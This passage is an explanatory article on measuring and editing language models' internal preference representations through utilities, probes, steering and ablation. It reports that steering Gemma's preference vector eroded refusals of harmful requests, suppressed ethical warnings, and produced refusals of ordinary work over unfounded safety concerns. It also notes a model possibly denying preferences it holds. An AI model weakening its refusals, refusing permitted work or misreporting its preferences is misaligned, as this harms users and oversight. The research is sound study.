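# Changing a language model's internal representation of its preferences

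## What a preference-related representation is and where an intervention can reach it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers train it first on a large amount of text and then on examples of how an assistant should behave, and the resulting models treat some options more favourably than others. Given the choice between writing a comic story and advising on a bribe, a typical assistant chooses the story, regardless of which request comes first. Part of what drives such choices can be found in the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt. A preference-related representation is a pattern in those numbers that tracks how favourably the model treats an option and that may help cause the choice.

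Researchers have tried to change preference-related representations in three ways. They add a term to the training objective that acts on the model's activations, train the model further on data that targets a preference, or edit the activations or weights directly. They need a measure of preference to tell whether an intervention worked.

### From choices to utilities

The usual way to measure a model's preferences is to have it choose between two options. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak". They used a forced choice, showing a model two descriptions at a time and asking which it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, instead showed the model two tasks and had it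 choose one to complete. The task it completes is a revealed preference. Answering a question about what it would prefer is closer to a stated preference, which is how Mazeika and colleagues classify their own method.

Choices are noisy. Ask the same question ten times and a model may pick x seven times and y three times. A Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, handles this by giving each option o a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, which gives the probability that x beats y:

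P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose option x has a mean of 1.0, the other option has a mean of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The numerator is 0.6, the denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should pick x roughly 73 times in 100. If both variances rise to 2 and the means stay the same, the denominator becomes 2 and the probability drops to Φ(0.3), about 0.62. An intervention can therefore change how often the model picks an option just by making its choices noisier or steadier, so a change in that rate does not by itself show that the model values the option differently.

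Fitting finds the means and variances that maximise the sum of n(x, y) · log P(x ≻ y) over all pairs asked, where n(x, y) is the number of times x was chosen over y. An option's fitted utility is its mean, μ(o). With 500 options there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about ten times each, so Mazeika and colleagues began with a random set and then favoured pairs whose fitted means were close together and whose members had few comparisons so far.

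A utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so only the relative gaps between utilities carry information. Because subtracting raw utilities has little meaning, comparing a model before and after an intervention requires correlating the two sets or first putting them on a common scale.

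Any set of choices has some best fit, so the fit needs to be checked. One check is whether it predicts choices that were not used in the fitting. Another is whether the choices form cycles, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic.

### Do forced choices measure preference?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that much of what such surveys measure comes from the format of the question. They gave opinion-survey items to five leading models of the time and varied only the direction of the answer scale and whether the model replied with a number or the full text of the answer, neither of which changes the meaning. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same items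 (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In a second experiment, the models judged pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for an explanation before the rating shifted the ratings significantly on three of the six value dimensions.

Their most awkward case for the utility approach takes up one of its own headline results. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, values lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues used the same eleven countries, and ran every pair in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of "No preference", it chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons, and every country scored exactly 0.50. (They averaged ratings and did not fit utility curves, so this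 is not a line-by-line replication. The contrast between the two scales doesn't depend on that.)

Defenders of forced choice have two replies, both supported by data. The first concerns the order of the options. When a model has no clear favourite in a pair, it often picks the same letter whichever option that letter labels. GPT-4o leans towards "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Asking each pair in both orders and pooling the answers turns "always A" into an even split, which is fitted as equal utility. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the letter habit as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has no other, and they found that pooling the two orders made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting held-out choices. Gilg and colleagues randomly assigned each pair one order when measuring utilities, which cancels position bias over many pairs but not within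 any single pair.

The other reply is that the utilities are stable and predictive. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the elicitation in seven languages, with typos and odd punctuation, with reworded questions, with different option labels, and after long stretches of software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated highly across these variants. They also predicted choices left out of the fit, and pure noise would produce neither result.

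So the replies address randomness, position and labels, but not the neutral option. Khan and colleagues also ran both orders, and every variant in the robustness checks kept the forced-choice format. Suppose a model consistently applies a tie-break whenever it isn't allowed to answer "neither". Its choices would be transitive, stable across languages and easy to predict on unseen pairs, but they would still disappear once the model could decline to choose.

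Neither experiment can distinguish between two explanations for that 100%. GPT-4o may be close to indifferent, with the forced format turning faint leanings into a ranking. Or training may have taught it to answer "no preference" to any question about the worth of lives, with the forced format getting past that trained answer. Mazeika and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, and say that the model may deny having such a preference if asked directly.

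Mazeika and colleagues also tested the utilities outside the "A or B" format. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is hard to explain if the utilities are only an artefact of the format, but the format could still have a considerable effect, especially on options whose utilities nearly tie. The objection is also weaker when a model receives two tasks and completes one, because what the model does is often what the researcher wants to know. Khan and colleagues say their work does not show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

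If a model's forced choices change after an intervention, that is good evidence that it now chooses differently in that format, but calling this a change in its preferences requires at least one further measure, using either a neutral option or open-ended behaviour.

### Activations, directions and probes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers of fixed length, a vector. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, the vector has 5,376 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vectors so far and adds the result:

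new h = h + layer output(h)

The running total h is called the residual stream. Layers can also use the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a request can hold information about the whole request. After the last layer, the model converts h into probabilities for the next token. The vectors are called activations. They depend on the prompt and last only until the run ends. The weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer computes.

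A direction in activation space is a vector v of length 1. The dot product v·h measures how far an activation h extends along v. Any activation is the sum of a part along v, equal to (v·h)v, and a remainder at right angles to v. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) reviews the evidence that features such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal lie roughly along such directions, with v·h as the strength of the feature. Braun accepts this for some features but thinks it is almost certainly false for all of them to work this way. An intervention on one direction may therefore affect only part of what drives a preference.

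To find a direction for preference, researchers train a linear probe, a function of the form

predicted utility = w·h + b

Researchers record the activation h for many tasks whose utilities have already been fitted, then choose the weight vector w and the constant b to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to set the penalty, and kept another 1,000 for testing. They took the activation at the token that closes the user's turn. They call the learned w the preference vector, and dividing it by its length gives a unit direction v.

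High probe accuracy shows that a linear function can recover information about preference from the model's activations, but it does not show that the model uses that information. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba, the probe predicted utilities even better than in Gemma, yet pushing activations along the probe's direction barely changed the model's choices.

### What the direction stands for

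Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones, which encode how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, representing an ice cream as cold is descriptive, while representing it as good is evaluative.

A probe can predict a model's preferences well without finding anything evaluative. If a model likes mathematics and dislikes requests for fraud, a direction that merely encodes "this is mathematics" will predict utility quite well. Keeping the task fixed while changing how the model values it can distinguish the two kinds of representation. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt doesn't change the content of a task about cheese, so a purely descriptive reading of the task should stay the same, while an evaluative reading should rise. Gilg and colleagues therefore require that an evaluative representation predict what the model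 prefers across tasks and contexts, that it shift when the model's evaluation of a given task shifts, and that intervening on it change the model's choices. For comparison, they trained a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which captures the content of the prompt but not the chat model's activations. They concede that this probe also picked up some evaluative structure, so the two probes differ only in degree.

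A trait direction, also called a persona vector, represents how the model behaves, for instance how sycophantic or malicious it is. Researchers commonly build one by taking the average difference between the model's activations on texts that display the trait and texts that display its opposite, without using choices or utilities. For example, when a user wants help with a flattering letter to a manager, a descriptive representation encodes that the letter is about work, an evaluative one encodes how much the model favours this task compared with others, and a trait direction encodes how much the model flatters the user while helping.

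Steering along an evaluative direction should change which task the model chooses, while steering along a trait direction should change how it does every task. The distinction is less clear when a trait brings preferences with it, as malice does. Still, Gilg and colleagues found that steering along the preference vector made a model more evil when it was already playing an evil character, but left the default assistant's evilness at the bottom of the scale. A direction for evil would have made the default assistant more evil too.

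In one experiment on Gemma, Gilg and colleagues copied the activations at the end-of-turn token from a run with two tasks in one order into a run with the order reversed. This flipped the model's choice about 84% of the time in a set of 200 orderings. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the choice still flipped about 31% of the time. Part of what the token stores is therefore something like "pick the second task". A model has to turn its preference for a task into a choice of position at some point before it answers, so an edit late in the computation can reverse the answer without changing the evaluation behind it.

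### Three places to intervene

The most explicit way to change a representation through training is an auxiliary loss. A loss is the quantity that training reduces, and here it gains a second term:

total loss(θ) = task loss(θ) + λ · activation loss(θ)

θ stands for the weights, and the number λ sets how much the second term counts. The activation loss might be the squared gap between a probe's reading and some target value, which pulls the representation towards the target. It can equally serve to hold things still. When Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a model, they penalised the squared distance between its new and its original activations on general text, summed over layers. Either way the weights change, and the effect is present in every later run. Nobody can switch it off short of going back to a saved copy of the old weights.

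Targeted fine-tuning uses the ordinary training objective and puts all the choice into the data:

minimise over θ the average of −log Pθ(y | x) over the chosen pairs (x, y)

x is a prompt, y is the response the developer wants, and Pθ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response. Nothing in the formula refers to activations. Training settles on whatever weight changes lower the loss, and the representation of preference may move with the behaviour or may not. Mazeika and colleagues used a variant of this objective to pull a model's choices towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The weights change here as well, usually for good. The exception is LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. Take the additions out and the old model is back. The same trick works for training with an auxiliary loss.

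A direct edit involves no further training of the model. It comes in two basic forms:

steering: h → h + c·v

ablation: h → h − (v·h)·v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with c = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering moves every activation it is applied to by the same amount, so to favour one option over another, an experimenter has to apply it to that option's tokens and perhaps subtract it from the other's. Ablation removes each activation's component along v. If v is the direction of a probe, w·h becomes zero for every option and the probe always returns the constant b. This direction then no longer distinguishes the options, though other directions still may.

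Both edits leave the weights unchanged, so whoever runs the model can turn them on for one response and off for the next. They become permanent only if someone builds them into the weights. For ablation, this means multiplying every matrix that writes into the residual stream by (I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. For steering, it means adding c·v to a constant term in the layer. Someone also has to choose the layer, the tokens and the strength for each edit. The best layer for a probe may not be the best layer for steering. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found that layer 32 was best for probing and layer 23 was best for steering. They give the strength c as a fraction of the average length of the activation vector, so 0.06 in their experiments means a push of 6% of that length.

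### Side effects and how to look for them

A side effect is a change in any behaviour or capability that the intervention was not meant to change. The definition only works if the developer has said beforehand what the intervention is for.

Steering along v can have side effects because v may overlap with the directions of other features. If u is a unit direction for another feature, steering by c along v changes the reading along u by c·(u·v). When u·v is 0.3, a push of 10 along v also changes the reading along u by 3. Braun calls such directions entangled, and cites earlier work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Perpendicular directions are safer, but side effects are still possible because the later layers are not linear and can mix features that were separate. Fine-tuning has no single v to inspect, so its side effects are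 harder to predict from geometry.

The most obvious side effect to test for is a change in other preferences, but it is also the easiest to test for badly. Because utilities are relative, making one option more attractive must lower the win rate of every option it competes with, so those losses are part of the intended effect. The informative comparisons are those in which neither option was a target, because a shift in those choices means the intervention changed something other than the target preference.

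Testing capabilities requires standard exams, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test over many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These exams detect general damage but little else. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model into a sadist that picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs of tasks, yet it scored within about one point of the original model on both exams.

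Coherence, or whether the text still makes sense, matters most for steering, because strong enough steering degrades the output. A second model usually grades coherence, and it should do so at every steering strength the experimenters report. They should also report how many outputs fail, because a success rate computed only over usable answers can look excellent even as the share of usable answers falls.

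Tests of refusal should check whether the model still declines harmful requests and whether it has begun to decline harmless ones. These tests are nearly essential for preference interventions because harmful requests rank near the bottom of a typical assistant's utilities. An intervention that makes unattractive tasks more attractive may therefore also weaken refusal, as positive steering along the preference vector did in Gemma-3-27B.

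## Steering the preference vector in Gemma-3-27B

To find the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues took 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real chatbot conversations, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. They fitted utilities to Gemma's choices between pairs of tasks and trained the probe on those utilities.

### Fitting the probe

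The probe is a ridge regression, which picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (μᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

Here μᵢ is the fitted utility of task i, hᵢ is its end-of-turn activation, and α sets the size of the penalty. The probe has 5,376 weights and is fitted to 4,000 tasks, so without the penalty it could reproduce every training utility exactly, including the noise. The exact value of α matters little. At layer 32 the validation correlation was 0.870 at the best setting, and it fell by less than 0.01 when α was about five times smaller or larger.

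Each hᵢ comes from a prompt that contains only task i. The pairwise choices supply the probe's target, but its input never includes a pair of tasks. In the comments on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, a reader suggested that the probe might be detecting which text is likely to come next rather than anything like a valuation. The reply was that a prompt with only one task contains no other option to compare it with. That is a fair answer about comparisons, but the closing token could still encode whether the model is about to help or refuse, which would also correlate with utility.

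On test tasks from a separate round of choices, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma, accounting for about three quarters of the variance, and at 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. To check that the probe had not just learned which topics a model likes, Gilg and colleagues also trained on 13 of their 14 topics and predicted utilities in the one left out, repeating this for every topic. The correlations dropped to 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen, a small loss for a probe with no examples from the topic.

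Both probes beat the text-encoder baseline, and by more on left-out topics. The strength of this evidence depends on the encoder. The earlier write-up used one with only 22 million parameters, which reached 0.35 across topics, against 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. A commenter objected that this was not a fair baseline and proposed an encoder with 8 billion parameters. The larger encoder came close to the 0.63 obtained from the activations of Gemma's base model (the network before its training as an assistant). A good part of the original gap, though not all of it, therefore came from using a weak encoder. The published comparison uses the larger one.

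### Testing for an evaluative representation

Accuracy on held-out tasks is the least demanding test of a probe. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, calls it weak decodability. Strong decodability requires the same probe to stay accurate, without retraining, after someone changes the inputs the feature depends on. Steerability requires the model to use the signal in its decisions. Gilg and colleagues' three tests for an evaluative representation follow a similar order: prediction across contexts, response to a change in valuation, and control over choices.

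When the prompt included an instruction such as "you adore cheese" or its opposite, the change in the probe's score for a task correlated with the change in how often the model chose it, at about 0.95 for tasks about the instruction's subject. The correlation was still 0.86 in a harder test where the subject appeared in an unrelated type of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told to hate cheese. In a third test, the prompt gave the model a ten-sentence biography, with one sentence changed to add an interest or an aversion. Between the two versions of the biography, the probe's score rose most for the matching task, out of 50 tasks, in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

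They also used an evil persona prompt, which described a cruel character with no redeeming qualities. They paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless task on the same topic, supplied an answer that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of that answer. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than their harmless partners under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. With the text encoder, given the same conversations, harmful tasks scored lower under both, by 3.23 points under the assistant and 1.01 points under the evil persona.

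This is good evidence that the Gemma probe contains something beyond a description of the text, but it is narrower than the headline result. The gap between harmful and harmless flipped cleanly only in Gemma, at the end of the supplied answer. It shrank towards zero without crossing it at the end of the answer in Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models. The encoder's gap also shrank by about two thirds, and an instruction to lie flipped the sign of the encoder's gap between true and false statements.

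Gilg and colleagues also used true and false statements to test consistency across contexts. Although the probe was trained only on tasks, its scores for true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When Gemma was told to play a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. This reversal would be expected if the direction represented what the current character favours, but not if it represented factual truth.

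The results across personas fit the same reading. The evil persona's utilities correlate slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.146), so a probe that predicted only the assistant's tastes should do worse than chance on the evil persona. Instead, when the assistant's probe was applied to activations from the evil persona, its predictions correlated with that persona's own utilities at +0.243. This correlation is weak, explaining about 6% of the variance, but it has the expected sign. In all 42 ordered pairings of seven prompted personas, the first persona's probe predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did, though transfer nearly vanished for a persona that the researchers trained into Qwen's weights.

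### Steering a choice between two tasks

Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in one prompt, then added the preference vector, scaled by c, to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The vector comes from a probe trained at layer 23, and c is again a fraction of the average activation length. They tested 150 pairs, balanced between harmful and harmless tasks. Among trials where Gemma made a choice, the probability that it picked the task with the added vector rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The refusal rate stayed near its unsteered level, so excluding refusals does not explain the result.

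The swing was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. With enough steering, the assistant would pick the harmful task and the evil persona would pick the harmless one. The evil persona's choice followed whichever task received the positive push, which is evidence against the rival explanation that the vector makes the model more obedient to its persona prompt. More obedience should have sent the evil persona towards harm whichever task was pushed. Across six persona prompts, the average went from about 0.05 to 0.95.

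Steering only one of the two tasks gave about half the swing, 0.498. When both tasks were harmless, a negative push on one reliably made the assistant less likely to choose it, while a positive push had little effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the positive effect saturates because the assistant already values most ordinary tasks highly. Under the evil persona, which dislikes harmless tasks, a positive push on one task in such a pair raised the probability of choosing it above 0.7.

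The researchers chose layer 23 using a first set of 50 pairs, with coefficients up to 0.05. They adopted the range from −0.06 to +0.06 after inspecting the results on the 150 pairs, so they describe it as exploratory. Two pairs appear in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contain a task from the first set. Choosing an endpoint after seeing the results can exaggerate an effect, so the exact figures of 0.01 and 0.99 may be somewhat too extreme. But it is hard to see how this could produce a near-total reversal of choice when a random push of equal size does nothing.

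The choice of layer probably matters far more than the choice of endpoint. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had reported a much weaker effect on the same model using a probe from layer 31. The best coefficient shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points on 300 pairs where the model had no firm preference, so its choices should have been easy to shift. This comparison is rough because the two experiments also used different pairs and probes. But a later sweep, with a separate probe for each of 20 layers, found that steering had little effect before layer 17, and that the effect peaked at layer 23 and fell sharply above layer 35.

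### Why the best layer for reading is not the best for steering

Probe accuracy at a layer depends on what information is present there. Successful steering also requires later layers to use the changed information to produce the answer. In Gemma, probe accuracy plateaus from about layer 26 to layer 35 and then declines slowly, while steering works from layer 17 to layer 26.

The copying experiment at the end-of-turn token helps explain the mismatch. Gilg and colleagues copied that token's activation from one run to another at a single layer. Copying at layers up to 24 almost never flipped the model's choice. From layer 28 to layer 34 it flipped the choice more than half the time, and at layer 35 the effect dropped to almost nothing. On their tentative account, the model first computes how it values each task at the task's own tokens, then gathers the result at the end-of-turn token, where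 later layers use it to produce the answer. Most of that transfer is over by layer 32, so steering the task tokens there comes too late to change most of what the end-of-turn token receives. The probe can still read the information from the task tokens because it remains there after it stops affecting the choice.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation when studying emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the layer where a probe best identified emotion across these formats was seven layers after the one where steering worked best. Adding a direction for joy at the probe's best layer raised the measured probability of joy in the output by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Adding it at four earlier layers together raised the probability by 0.55, and the paper bases its claim of a 26-fold gap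 on this difference.

The ratio of 26 compares pushing at four layers with pushing at one. A fairer comparison from the same results uses a single push at layer 18, which had an effect of 0.15, about seven times the effect at the probe's best layer, though its confidence interval just includes zero. The probe's best layer was also the last of the model's 28, where almost no computation remains for a push to influence. The general point still holds, but the ratio of 26 is not a reliable guide to other models.

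Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer also does not carry over to Gemma. They found the best steering layer between 48% and 74% of the way through all three of their models and recommend that band. Gemma has 62 layers, so layer 23 is only 37% of the way through, and the whole steering window lies between 27% and 42%. A plausible reason is that the two groups steered at different positions. Wang and colleagues steered while the model was writing its answer, whereas Gilg and colleagues steered the task tokens in the prompt, where steering must act before the closing token collects the choice. If so, experimenters have to find the best layer for each position by testing steering there.

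Besides timing, a good probe can steer badly because training gives weight to any direction that helps prediction, including directions that later layers ignore. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identified the directions at each layer with the most downstream effect and restricted the probe to them. The restricted probes steered much better, especially in early and middle layers, and their median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. This suggests that much of an ordinary probe contributes little to either detection or steering.

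Looking at the probe also doesn't show which part is useful. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment that broke a truth probe into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. Removing features chosen with the help of their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times the rate for removing the features that lined up best with the probe's weights.

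Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at one layer changed the probe's reading at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers and behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers made the change persist to the output. In Gemma, steering at layer 23 alone gave near-total control of choice, so any reversal by later layers was too weak to matter.

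### Side effects on refusal, ethical judgement and coherence

In the choice experiment, Gilg and colleagues steered only the tokens of the two tasks. To look for wider effects, they steered every token, this time at layer 25, while Gemma responded to a single request. The resulting rates therefore come from a broader intervention than the one that produced the shift from 0.01 to 0.99.

On a set of harmful requests, Gemma complied 0% of the time without steering, 45% at c = +0.03, and 65% at c = +0.05. A second model judged compliance, counting a response only if it delivered what the request asked for. Under the evil persona, steering at c = +0.03 raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95%. Steering at c = −0.05 reduced compliance with benign requests from 100% to 70%, and compliance with sensitive but legitimate requests fell to 35%.

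Gilg and colleagues give some evidence that the vector does more than control whether the model refuses or obeys, a possibility these figures alone cannot rule out. Strong steering in either direction could make the model decline ordinary work, but for different reasons. Under negative steering it cited unfounded safety concerns, and under positive steering it turned down work as beneath it. When asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, it answered 0 at the negative end and 12 at the positive end. They also report that negative steering does not always produce refusals, unlike steering along the refusal direction identified in earlier work. These are mostly illustrative cases, so they show that the vector is not only a refusal direction but don't measure how much refusal it contains.

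The rise in compliance may be partly the intended effect, because the steering makes all tasks more attractive, including harmful ones. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Gilg and colleagues wrote nine long business prompts with an ethical problem somewhere in the details, and a harmless version of each with a routine detail in place of the problem. Steering only the tokens of the routine detail at c = −0.05 led the model to raise an ethical concern about the harmless versions in 49% of trials, compared with none without steering. When they steered a neutral passage of similar length in the same prompts, the rate was 2%. Positive steering on a real problem suppressed the warning the model would otherwise have given.

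The 49% figure is rough because each prompt had five trials at each strength, but it is far higher than 2%. Steering changed how the model judged a fact in a document, and that judgement contributed to a warning to the user, even though these prompts didn't involve a choice. If an operator steered a topic's tokens to make it less appealing, the model could therefore give false warnings about the topic as well as choose it less often.

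Larger coefficients make the output incoherent, but how large they must be depends on the setting. In the choice experiment, about 90% of outputs were still coherent at |c| = 0.10. When every token was steered and the model wrote an open-ended answer, at most 4% of outputs were incoherent up to c = 0.05, rising to 11% at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. The compliance rates above were measured at coefficients where outputs were still mostly coherent, so garbled text does not explain them. The usable range is narrow, though, since the coefficient that produced 65% compliance (c = 0.05) is half the one that made nearly all outputs incoherent.

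### The failure on Qwen

Steering had much less effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, even though its probe predicts utilities well. Gilg and colleagues steered it in the same way at six layers. The largest swing, at the layer where the probe was most accurate, was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Raising the coefficient to as much as 2, which adds a vector twice as long as the activation itself, produced swings between 0.05 and 0.17 with no steady trend.

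Gilg and colleagues favour an architectural explanation. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which layers contain many small sub-networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. Earlier work found that steering along a single direction has weaker effects in such models, and that methods that act on the routing can restore control. Gilg and colleagues say their result is consistent with this, but they draw no stronger conclusion from one model and ten pairs of tasks.

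Lu, Song and Wang (2025) provide some support for the architectural reading in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They steered an evaluative direction in eight models without expert routing and changed the judgements of all eight. Five of the models were from the Qwen family and one had 72 billion parameters, so neither size nor family seems to prevent steering by itself. However, judging statements is a different task from choosing between two requests.

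A simpler possibility, which the pilot did not rule out, is that it missed the layers where steering works in Qwen. The six layers it tested were at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90% of the model's depth. Gemma's entire steering window, from 27% to 42%, falls between the first two. If Qwen's window is at a similar depth, the pilot skipped it, and raising the coefficient at the layer where the probe performs best would not have compensated. Scanning the layers between 25% and 50% would test this and take little compute.

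Until someone tries steering Qwen from other places in the model, its result has at least two possible explanations. The preference direction may influence choices from a place nobody has tried, or it may be a by-product that correlates with choices without contributing to them. Because of this second possibility, *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats readout combined with steering as a stronger test than either alone. Gilg and colleagues therefore have an evaluative representation in Gemma but only a candidate in Qwen, according to the third of their own criteria.

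### Valence and emotion directions

Lu and colleagues found their direction without fitting utilities. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct statements on contested topics and had it support or oppose each one, or rate it from 0 to 9. They took the first principal component of the activations at the last token, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. At layer 28 of 48, it accounted for 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision. They call it the Valence-Assent Axis because it tracks both how positive a word is and whether the model accepts a statement as true.

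Steering along the axis changed the model's choices only when the options differed in valence. When the model chose between two words in a neutral context, steering shifted it strongly towards the positive or the negative word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" (a slope of 0.795 against the steering coefficient). For pairs such as "apple" and "banana", the slope was 0.03, not distinguishable from zero. Steering also changed the model's ratings of value statements and its classification of news headlines as positive or negative. Lu and colleagues had restricted the coefficients to a range in which responses to the value statements rose steadily, which guaranteed a steady effect on those statements but not on words or headlines.

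None of this shows that the axis governs what a model would rather do. Picking "correct" over "incorrect" leads to no further work, whereas Gemma had to complete the task it picked. The two directions may still be related, since the preference vector also separates true from false statements, so steering with it might affect factual accuracy. When Lu and colleagues steered against the right answer on factual questions, the model reasoned coherently from false premises to the wrong answer. In open-ended arguments about debatable claims, the share of responses with sound reasoning was 66.7% at the strongest negative setting and 36.7% at the strongest positive one. A coherence check would miss much of this because the text makes sense, and tests of refusal and ethical flagging would miss it too, so anyone who steers a preference vector should also check factual accuracy.

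Gilg and colleagues report that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, by comparing average activations over stories written to convey different emotions. Steering along these directions changed what the model generated. A change in the emotional character of the text doesn't show whether the model would also pick a different task, and because the directions were learned from stories, they may not be related to the model's own choices. The preference vector is trained to predict choices directly.

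### What the authors claim about AI welfare

Part of the motivation for the project was the question of whether AI systems could matter morally. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes two ways they might, through robust agency, which involves pursuing goals through states such as desires, or through sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Both plausibly involve evaluative representations, since many philosophers take desires to be evaluative representations that drive behaviour, and often understand pleasure and pain in evaluative terms too.

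Gilg and colleagues claim that evaluative representations which help cause choices meet a necessary condition for moral status under several prominent theories, though they do not claim that the condition is sufficient. Such a representation would arguably amount to a good or bad experience if it were conscious, but they did not investigate consciousness, and they say their results do not show that language models can have such experiences. The choice experiments measure which task the model does, so they could not show whether doing it feels like anything.

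They also think that personas are better candidates than models for being the subject, if there is one. Being something for which life can go well or badly seems to require broadly consistent preferences, and a single model can play both an assistant that avoids harmful tasks and a villain that seeks them out. The earlier write-up gives a reason not to infer welfare quickly from probe results. A probe on Gemma's base model also predicted the assistant's utilities fairly well, though a network with no assistant training is not a plausible robust agent. Either the base model already represents what the character it is writing would value, or it has descriptive features that correlate with value and that the model learns to use for evaluation in later training. The steering results can't distinguish between these explanations because they concern only the finished assistant model.

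## Removing or remapping a preference direction

Steering along the preference vector gives near-total control over Gemma's choices between two tasks, but it doesn't show that the model needs that vector to choose. One way to test this is to remove the signal and see whether the choices change. Representation surgery removes it with a fixed mathematical map, which the experimenter computes once from recorded activations and applies whenever the model runs. The crudest map deletes one direction. More precise maps delete everything a linear probe could use, or move the activations of one group of inputs onto those of another.

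### Deleting one direction

Gilg and colleagues ablated the preference vector in Gemma-3-27B, removing the component along it from every token's activations at one or more layers. They then had the model choose between pairs of tasks and compared its most common choice over three random seeds with its choice before the ablation. The choices matched on 98% to 99% of pairs at every layer they tested, including layer 23, where steering works best.

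As a control, they ablated five random directions at the same layers. Agreement fell to between 75% and 96%, so ablating a random direction disturbed the choices more than ablating the preference vector did. Their simplest interpretation is that the model computes its choice from many directions and can do without the preference vector, while a random direction may overlap with some that the model does use. They also allow that removing any one of 5,376 directions may be too small a change to matter.

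The control result does not fit either interpretation well. A random direction accounts for on average 1/5,376 of an activation's squared length, so deleting it changes the activation by about 1.4% of its length. Such a small edit surprisingly changed up to a quarter of the choices. The control directions had the same length as the preference vector, but deleting them can still remove a different amount of each activation. A control matched on the amount removed would be easier to interpret.

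Removing one direction can strongly affect other behaviours. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. In 19 instruction-tuned models, fixing the activations' component along one direction at its average value, across a band of layers, left an average of 6% of that influence. Doing the same with a random direction left 99–100%. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a direction linked to derailed responses reduced the number of such responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the test items and from 23 to 5 in the other.

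That second experiment ablated the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can restore the component after a single-layer edit. This could also explain the Gemma result where the edit covered only one layer. A full ablation in Gemma would need a separate direction for each layer, rather than one vector repeated throughout, because its early-layer probes are nearly orthogonal to its late-layer ones.

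*Value Entanglement* (2026) did use a separate direction for each layer to ablate values such as morality. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results in validation, so the experiment doubled it:

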